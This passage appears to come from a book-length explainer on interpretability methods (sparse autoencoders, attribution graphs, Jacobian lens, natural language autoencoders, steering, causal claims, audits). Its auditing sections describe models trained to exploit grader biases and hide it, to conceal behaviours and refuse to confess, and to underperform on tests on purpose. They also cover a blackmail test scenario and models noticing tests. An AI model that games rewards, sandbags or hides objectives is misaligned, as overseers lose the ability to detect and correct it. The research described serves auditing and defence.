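Both explanations rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty favours the Texas one. The penalty makes sense if a passage usually involves only a few of the many concepts a model can represent, but that is an assumption. If the passage was in fact a French recipe, the autoencoder would give the wrong explanation.

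The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate strengths. Texas at a strength of 4.95 has a reconstruction error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, for a total of 0.4975, which is lower than the total of 0.5 at a strength of 5. Several later designs are meant to reduce this bias.

The features come out without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and suggests a label, which may be wrong or too broad. By 2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when its researchers increased that feature's strength, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

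Researchers judge an autoencoder by how closely it rebuilds the activations, how few features it needs, and how much worse the model predicts text when it uses the rebuilt activations. They lose any information in the activations that the features fail to rebuild. Barez and colleagues list other known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, broad features that split into narrower ones, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

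### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. To show those links, Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs, which they describe as tracing the intermediate steps between a specific prompt and the response. Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin".

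The answer alone doesn't reveal how the model got there. It might have stored a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital of Texas. To find out, the researchers did roughly the following:

1. They trained a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons, made of sparse features similar to those of an autoencoder.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active. They also recorded the attention, meaning how much each position drew on earlier ones, and held it fixed for the rest of the analysis.
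3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. With the attention fixed, a contribution is just the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection.
4. They added error terms for anything the substitute failed to reproduce, removed the weakest connections, and grouped similar features by hand.

In an example with invented numbers, a feature for Texas has a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature. A feature for capitals contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and one for Dallas contributes 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The total is 3.7, and Texas accounts for just over half of it.

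In the real graph, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". So the model represented an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers then tested it on the original model. They replaced the Texas features with features for California and left the prompt alone. The model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced the capital of California, so this is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer. (How much of an answer such a test explains is a harder question, which the next section takes up.)

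The same method revealed the two paths in Claude's addition of 36 and 59, but it often fails. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases in the paper are ones that worked. The graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to some words rather than others. Each graph covers only one prompt, so a graph for a question about Dallas may not describe how the model handles one about Mumbai.

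### Words that the model might say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a quicker method called the Jacobian lens, which produces a ranked list of words for any layer and position in the text.

An older method, the logit lens, takes activations from a layer partway through the model and applies the model's last step, which converts activations into a score for every token. This gives sensible words in later layers but mostly nonsense in earlier ones, because the layers between those and the output change how the model represents information.

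The Jacobian lens corrects for those changes. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in each activation at a middle layer would change the activations at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts, which gives one large table of numbers for each layer. To read a new set of activations, they multiply it by the table and then apply the model's last step. An activation can make a word more likely in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Averaging filters out those effects and leaves the words that the activation tends to make more likely in general, now or later in the text.

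When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the patterns for "spider" and "ant" were present, then swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated this with 50 other questions that need an unstated intermediate step, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs. This suggests that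 the pattern for "spider" doesn't just have some "8" mixed into it.

Researchers can also use the lens to follow a longer calculation. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order at successively higher layers.

About 25 of these word patterns are meaningfully active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. They matter a lot for multi-step reasoning, though. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that such reasoning fell to near zero when researchers removed the most active patterns. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

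The list of words can leave out information that the model uses. In an experiment with a Spanish passage, researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have used information about the language in both tasks, but only naming an author depended on the pattern that the lens can read, so a researcher who relied on the lens would miss whatever kept the text in Spanish.

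The lens is also limited to words that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Exchanges worked well for countries but poorly for number words. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens finds the wrong patterns for them.

Researchers also have to interpret the list of words. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant with the opportunity to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Two words are easy to overinterpret, so the researchers checked by suppressing the patterns for these and related words. The model had never threatened blackmail in this test, but with the patterns suppressed, it sometimes did.

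### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) go further in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, producing whole paragraphs about a model's activations. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, takes the activations from one position in one layer and describes them in text. The other, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone.

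The Anthropic researchers first train both copies on summaries. To get these, they give Claude Opus 4.5 a piece of text and ask what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at the point where the text stops. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The researchers then drop the summaries and train both copies only on the round trip from activations to text and back, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts that lead to a close reconstruction.

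They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

Suppose the activations are 3 and 4, and their averages over many texts are 1 and 2. Guessing the averages gives a squared error of 4 + 4 = 8. If the reconstructor produces 2 and 3, the error is 1 + 1 = 2, and the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The real NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so the final text still loses between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in the activations.

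An NLA is most useful when researchers don't know what to look for and so are unlikely to have trained a probe for it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's texts kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

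The researchers can also edit the NLA's text to steer the model. Opus 4.6 normally finished a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the NLA's text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. It also led to lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

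### How well do the texts help an auditor?

To test whether NLAs help in a realistic investigation, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that colleagues had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the programs that grade AI outputs. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the invented paper, graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

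Another AI system, acting as auditor, had to discover why the model behaved oddly. To succeed, it had to establish that the model had knowledge of the graders' biases, not just notice the chocolate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not one for the graders' biases.

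That is a big relative improvement, though the auditors with NLAs still failed more than five times out of six. The researchers also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for these biases. The general concept didn't appear in the output of NLAs from a later layer. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not have that earlier work to guide the choice of layer. When auditors could search the documents that contained the invented paper, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

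### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLA texts contain false statements. The text for the carrot couplet quoted a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

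The researchers found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more reliable than claims that appeared once. They therefore recommend reading the texts for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

Anyone can check a claim about the passage against the passage itself, but a claim about what the model suspects or intends is much harder to check. The researchers therefore looked at whether such claims changed when they should. NLA texts suggested that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in a well-known set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the figure tended to fall. This is decent evidence that the texts reflect something real, but not that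 any particular sentence is right. In the blackmail test, the NLA texts mentioned testing less often than the model's own written output did, partly because the researchers could sample only 50 positions from each response.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false text

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the verbalizer's description can be false even when the reconstructor recovers the right activations from it. For the reconstruction to work, the text has to contain enough information to identify the activations, and it can do that without describing them truthfully.

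Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cat" whenever the activations concerned dogs and "dog" whenever they concerned cats. The reconstructor, which trains alongside it, would learn the same code, so the reconstructions would be perfect even though all the descriptions were wrong.

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so the NLA doesn't seem to hide information in the exact wording or order. These tests wouldn't detect swapped meanings, though. If the NLA used "cat" to mean a dog, the French word for "cat" could still mean a dog. The general themes are usually right, which is better evidence against a wholesale swap.

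False details can survive training if they are related to the passage. When the researchers deleted single claims from the texts, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a related false claim did more damage than removing an unrelated false claim. This makes sense, because the name of a Korean king who isn't in the passage still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Training on reconstruction alone therefore somewhat rewards the verbalizer for naming him.

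A text describing a model's activations may leave out things that matter even if it is good enough to identify them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The texts were good enough to pick out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the verbalizing model did.

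Some researchers have stopped treating the reconstruction score as a measure of truth. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a text separately. It also distinguishes between the score from the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer and the score from an independent reconstructor. This is a sensible precaution, because a verbalizer and reconstructor that train together could develop a private code.

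In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on several practical tasks. Results on all the tasks improved early in training. After that, the NLAs' texts got worse at revealing a book's historical period and the technique behind a maths answer, while the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces details that help an auditor because those details may be less useful for reconstruction.

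In a short final phase of training, the researchers had another language model reward claims it could verify and penalise ones it could show to be false. The NLA texts then became substantially more accurate. When this phase ran longer, the texts became vague and full of hedges, which also avoids false claims. The texts could also reveal information that Qwen3-8B couldn't give in its own answers. Qwen3-8B identified the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from NLA texts about its own activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so the advantage of using the texts may shrink as models improve.

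One task resembled the planted hints of the previous section. Qwen3-8B had given a wrong answer to a question that came with a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from the NLA text whether the hint had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor the improved design helped. Bazzani and Mossing mention a similar result from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The employer wants to know whether changing the names on the CVs would change the model's behaviour, and for now she would learn more from her 200 pairs.

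*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step method meant to reduce false descriptions of a model's activations. The system first reconstructs the source text from the activations, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. A reader can inspect the reconstruction, which makes some errors easier to catch. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the strongest alternative, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. However, recovering what a model has read does not show how the model used it.

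NLAs also take a lot of computation. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the training on reconstruction took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each position it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a text of more than about ten thousand tokens. They also call the verbalizer itself a black box, because nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given claim.

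### Building a model with labels

All of these methods try to interpret a model after it has been trained. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, instead trained a language model to use labelled concepts from the start. The model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked words rather than only to predict the next one.

To train Steerling, Guide Labs built a system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. Steerling has a concept module between its transformer layers and the final step that scores the tokens. The module splits each token's score into contributions from separate concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the labels don't cover.

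In the example of the note to the landlord, "Hi" had a score of 3 after the user asked for a friendly tone. In a model like Steerling, that score might consist of 2 from a concept for informal writing, 0.7 from one for letters and 0.3 from the remainder. These contributions add up exactly to the score because the model calculates it by adding them. A user who wants a different note can turn a concept up or down directly.

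Steerling can also trace an output to the parts of the prompt that affected it. Methods such as SHAP need an artificial rule for treating a word as absent, but Steerling's training used masked words throughout, so it has learned to work without them. It can also retrieve training data related to the output, which might have helped OpenAI find the source of the goblins.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's average results on standard tests are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the concept module. To measure the module's effect more directly, the researchers trained many smaller models with and without it. The module slightly reduced performance, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. It makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the researchers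 expect it to make up less than 1% in the largest models. Their measures of interpretability also improved as the models grew.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that built the model, which has 8 billion parameters and is far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The exact sum also covers only the last step. A transformer with billions of weights still computes how strongly each concept applies, and its layers are no easier to read than those of other models. If Steerling rejected an applicant, the sum might show a large contribution from a concept for lack of experience. The name on the CV could have helped activate that concept, and the list of concepts wouldn't show this, though the scores for the parts of the prompt might.

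### Who gets to look?

All of these methods require access to a model's internals. Someone who uses a closed product through a website or an API receives only its outputs, so they can't train a probe on its activations or use an NLA to describe them. Anthropic's researchers can do this with Claude because they have its weights. Outsiders can read what they publish but can't repeat the work on their own conversations with Claude.

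Researchers studying a model with public weights are limited mostly by skill and computing power, and some of the tools are free. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes the tools on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Visitors can chat with Gemma-3-27B or Llama-3.3-70B and read NLA texts about the tokens in the conversation. Programmers can make 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, which should be enough for a CV.

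| Method | What a person needs besides the model's weights |
|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples and an ordinary computer for the probe itself |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large collection of activations to train one, or a ready-made one, which Neuronpedia offers for several Qwen models and others |
| Attribution graph | A substitute for part of the model, and a lot of patience |
| Jacobian lens | About 1,000 prompts and the published code, or Neuronpedia's demonstration |
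| Natural language autoencoder | Two more trained copies of the model, or Neuronpedia's demonstration |
| Built-in concepts | A model that somebody trained this way, such as Steerling |

Even people with full access to a model do not fully understand how it works. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Many researchers work on interpretability methods mainly to catch dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss, but Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to do this. The standards for a convincing result are still changing.

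The employer could switch to a model with published weights and hire somebody to examine it. She would then have a real chance of finding out which concepts are active while it processes a CV. But the findings would apply only to that model, so they wouldn't explain why the closed product she used before had rejected an applicant.

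## How far do findings from inside a model explain a particular answer?

A user asks a chatbot "How do I kill the lights in my room?" and the model refuses to help. A researcher with access to its weights finds that a feature for danger was active while the model read the request. She reports that the model refused because its danger feature was active. This sounds like the explanation the user was missing, but it could mean at least three things:

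1. The danger feature tends to be active when the model refuses.
2. Changing the danger feature changes how often the model refuses.
3. This refusal would not have happened without the danger feature.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls these levels association, intervention and counterfactual, and applies them to causal claims of every kind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply them to research on language models and argue that evidence for one level does not justify a claim at the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, since a word like "encodes" can suggest any of the three levels. They do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

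### Does the feature accompany refusals?

Researchers can record a model's activations over many prompts and then look for a pattern that accompanies refusals, for example with a probe. Because models refuse most dangerous requests and answer most harmless ones, such a pattern might represent danger, the decision to refuse, or something else that dangerous requests have in common.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) got round this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying requests that models had handled wrongly. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they recorded activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole input, after the fixed markers that the software adds to show that the user has finished. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that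 it answered. They then checked which average the wrongly handled requests were closer to.

| Request | Closer average at the end of the request | Closer average at the end of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

So at the end of the request, the activations mostly reflected its danger, and at the end of the input, they mostly reflected the model's decision. Removing the closing markers also made refusals less common, with Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests falling from 96% to 58.9%.

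This casts doubt on the researcher's explanation. The question about the lights is harmless, and when these models refused harmless requests, their internal activity at the end of the request still tended to represent it as harmless. If the chatbot resembles them, its danger feature may not have been active, and she may have mislabeled a refusal feature as a danger feature.

Even if the label is right, the danger feature could accompany refusals without causing them, because an earlier feature could produce both. For example, the word "kill" might activate a feature for violent language, which activates the danger feature and separately leads to the refusal.

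### Does changing the feature change refusals?

To find out whether a pattern affects refusals, researchers can change it and leave the prompt alone. The usual method is activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the pattern (called the steering vector), α is a number that sets the strength, and h′ is the list the model uses instead of h. Lindsey's concept injection, which put "dust" into Claude's activations, was the same operation.

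The steering vector often comes from a subtraction like Lindsey's. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) subtracted a model's average activations for 128 harmless requests from its average for 128 harmful ones. The strength can also be negative. If v were 3 and −1, a strength of −1 would change a harmful request's activations from 6 and 1 to 3 and 2.

Adding such a vector can make a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it can make the model answer harmful ones. Since the prompt is the same each time, this is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But a vector that only pushed the model towards saying "Sorry, I can't" would have the same effect, even if it had nothing to do with danger.

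Zhao, Huang and colleagues told these apart by adding a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm. The right answer is "No", which is also what a model might say when it refuses. Steering with the refusal pattern still tended to produce "No", while steering with the danger pattern tended to produce an answer such as "Certainly", so the danger pattern changed how the model judged the request. Steering with the danger pattern could also make the models refuse harmless requests, which is good evidence that changing this pattern changes refusals, at least in these three models.

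The forum post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a small Google model, Gemma-2-2b-it, that agreed to help with a laboratory experiment. When the researchers strengthened a feature for infectious disease, the model refused, and its refusal was about that topic. This shows that the feature can cause a refusal, but it doesn't explain any refusal the model produced on its own, because the model had agreed to help when nobody interfered.

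### Information that a model may not use

A probe can read information from a model's activations that the model may not use, such as whether an applicant has children. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for such unused information with the help of a finding from behavioural economics. People who have lost money tend to take more risk while the loss is only on paper, but less once they have settled it by transferring the money. The researchers wrote matched pairs of scenarios that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled, and gave them to Gemma 3 4B.

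Using 756 pairs, they subtracted the average layer 18 activations for the unsettled versions from the average for the settled ones. The result was a direction they could use both to read the activations and to steer them. On 756 new pairs, the settled version scored higher in 91.1% of cases. On 324 pairs about casinos and finance, the figure was 80.6%. So the activations contained information about whether a version was settled, and it was fairly easy to extract.

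The researchers then steered the model along the same direction on the 648 prompts in the casino and finance pairs. Each prompt asked for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. Positive steering strengths pushed towards "settled" and negative ones towards "unsettled".

| Strength of steering | Average change in bet (francs) | Average change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
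| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every row. If the direction governed the bets, pushing it opposite ways should have moved them opposite ways, but the average bet rose slightly in both cases. The risk level fell a little as the strength rose, but by less than a tenth of a point either way. Walsh and Barkett don't report margins of error, so this change could easily be noise.

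Reading the activations alone could have led someone to the wrong conclusion. Across all the prompts, each standard deviation increase in the reading went with a bet about 84 francs larger. This difference fell to about 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between the prompts, such as the topic and the amount of money.

The experiment covered one model and one layer, and the steering applied only to the last token. Only about 480 of the 648 prompts gave usable comparisons at each steering strength. In a rougher side test, steering barely changed whether the model classified a scenario as settled. So the direction may have been a poor way to change this information, and the model might still use the information in some form the experiment didn't reach.

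### What does steering explain?

When steering does change whether a model refuses, Joshi and colleagues say that it only "identifies a control handle". Researchers need more evidence to show that the model has an internal variable for refusal that its own computation uses. The steering vector might combine several concepts, or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. Joshi and colleagues would want to see that the vector works in new settings, affects little else and combines predictably with other changes.

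A researcher with a good steering vector, like a user with a good prompt, can change a model's output without knowing how the change comes about. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers can manipulate outputs this way but can't reliably predict the effects. One model, tested at many points in its training, could express anger in response to a prompt before steering could produce anger. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then quickly became effective. Steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust started to work later and remained weaker. Whether a vector works therefore depends on more than whether the model can express the concept.

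Researchers can also study how steering vectors work. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha computed refusal vectors for the same layer in three different ways. The vectors pointed between about 65 and 84 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no similarity. But they acted through largely the same connections, and the connections that mattered for one vector worked well for the others. When the researchers froze the attention scores, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect, so the vectors seem to change mainly what information attention passes along rather than where it comes from.

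That is progress in understanding steering. It is less helpful to the user who asked about the lights, because the experiment starts with the researchers' own intervention and doesn't explain how an ordinary request leads to a refusal.

Researchers had earlier hoped that finding where a model stores a fact would show them where to change it, but the results were disappointing. To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see where the probability recovered.

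In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts this way in GPT-J, an early open model. They also edited the weights at various layers to make the model give a false answer. Editing layer 6 worked almost perfectly on average, even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing results added about 0.1 percentage points, so although tracing measured a real effect, it didn't show where to edit.

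### Would this refusal have happened anyway?

An experiment on hundreds of prompts may not explain why the model refused the user's request. Suppose the model refuses her request in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 20 of 100 when the researcher removes the danger feature. The feature clearly matters, but some refusals would have happened without it.

If the researcher used the same 100 sets of random draws with and without the feature, between 10 and 20 sets would lead to a refusal both times. The number is at least 10 because 90 and 20 add up to 10 more than 100, and at most 20 because only 20 sets lead to a refusal without the feature. So between 70 and 80 of the 90 refusals would depend on the feature, and the chance that the user's refusal was one of them is between 78% and 89%. If the company had recorded the draws used for the user's conversation, the researcher could replay it with the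 same draws but without the feature to find out whether the refusal depended on it.

A researcher can test a model both with and without a feature, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. But she has to decide what "without the feature" means. She could set the feature's strength to zero, to its average over ordinary prompts, or to its strength for another prompt, such as "How do I turn off the lights in my room?" She could also let the later layers respond to the change or hold some of them fixed. These choices can give different results, so Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about what would have happened is incomplete until the researcher states what she held fixed.

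*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes two further problems with this kind of test. The simpler one is that an outcome can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the model refuses whenever a certain score is above 2, and the danger feature and a feature for violent language each add 3 to it.

| What the researcher removes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | Refuses |
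| The danger feature | 3 | Refuses |
| The violent language feature | 3 | Refuses |
| Both | 0 | Answers |

Removing either feature alone doesn't change the refusal, so a researcher who tests one at a time would conclude that neither caused it. The employer had the same problem with the rejected applicant who had both a gap in employment and too little experience. The researcher can test features in pairs, but 20 features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

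The other problem is that confirming each causal step separately doesn't show that the first step made a difference to the last. Suppose the word "kill" activates a feature that makes the model check the context, and the check leads it to recognise a harmless question and answer it. The model would also have answered if the user had written "turn off", so the answer didn't depend on the word "kill".

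### How much of the computation does the explanation cover?

Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California inside Claude. This showed that the intermediate step mattered, but not how much of the computation it accounted for. Researchers can measure how much an explanation covers by keeping only the connections it includes and seeing how much of the effect remains.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha did this for steering. They took the score of the token that the steered model would choose and subtracted the score of the token that the unsteered model would choose. They then compared this difference in three conditions:

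coverage = (named connections only − no steering) / (full steering − no steering)

If the difference is −2 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.8 when steering acts only through the named connections, the coverage is (4.8 + 2) / (6 + 2), or 85%. To reach 85%, the researchers needed about 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma 2 2B and about 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. Random sets with twice as many connections as needed reached less than 10% in the models where the researchers tried them.

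A figure like 85% is an average over many tokens and responses, so the coverage of one refusal could be much lower. It also measures only how well the connections reproduce an effect. A high figure doesn't mean that anyone understands the connections, because nobody can follow 16,100 of them in their head.

### Can there be more than one correct explanation?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a complete enough investigation would leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, or checking whether "only A" or "only B" is true.

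| A | B | A or B | A and B | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Examining the network may not show which of the two methods it uses, even though they go through different intermediate steps to reach what is always the same output. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each part had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543.

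They also started from two candidate methods and looked for units whose activations matched the methods' intermediate steps. The match had to hold both when they observed the activations and when they altered them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Unlike Moore's experimenter, who could not open the machine, these researchers could read and change every number in the network, yet they still had thousands of incompatible explanations.

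The problem got worse in slightly larger networks. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer interpretations, which offers some hope for language models, since they do many things with the same weights. But nobody has shown that the problem goes away in networks as large as language models.

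Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. This is persuasive for many purposes. If every good explanation of the refusal implies that the model would have answered "How do I turn off the lights?", the user can rely on that prediction, even if the explanations differ on which units caused the refusal.

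Joshi and colleagues object that an explanation may pass the chosen tests and then fail in a new setting, and that rival explanations can lead to different predictions about when this will happen. The reply therefore holds only for what the tests cover. As with the two programs for adding up numbers, the difference between rival explanations matters most to an engineer who plans to change the network. She may need an experiment to tell them apart.

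### Does access to the inside help in practice?

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model, much like the one that put chocolate in recipes, to exploit graders' biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send prompts through an API and did not find it.

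The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of inside access from the benefit of seeing the data. In later tests of natural language autoencoders on a similar model, auditors who could search the invented documents did well without reading the activations.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess it. The auditor was another AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

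| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers that start with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods used a wide variety of prompts written by another language model. None of them required access to activations, though they did require more freedom than an ordinary chat website gives its users. Steering towards honesty hindered the auditor, because the steered models often output false confessions of faults, which misled the auditor.

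Tools that used the activations helped with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with these tools. With the stronger training, it fell slightly below the rate for chat alone. One model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with two kinds of automatically varied prompts. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for AI governance and regulation.

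Part of the problem was the auditor. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, an excellent clue, but the auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is no longer a strong model, might get more out of the same tools. Prompting can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another audit, by Taylor and colleagues, in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

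These audits also differ from explaining an answer. An auditor could succeed in *AuditBench* by correctly guessing that a model opposes AI regulation, without knowing how the model produced any of its answers. Good prompts may be the better tool for discovering what a model tends to do.

### A standard for explaining one answer

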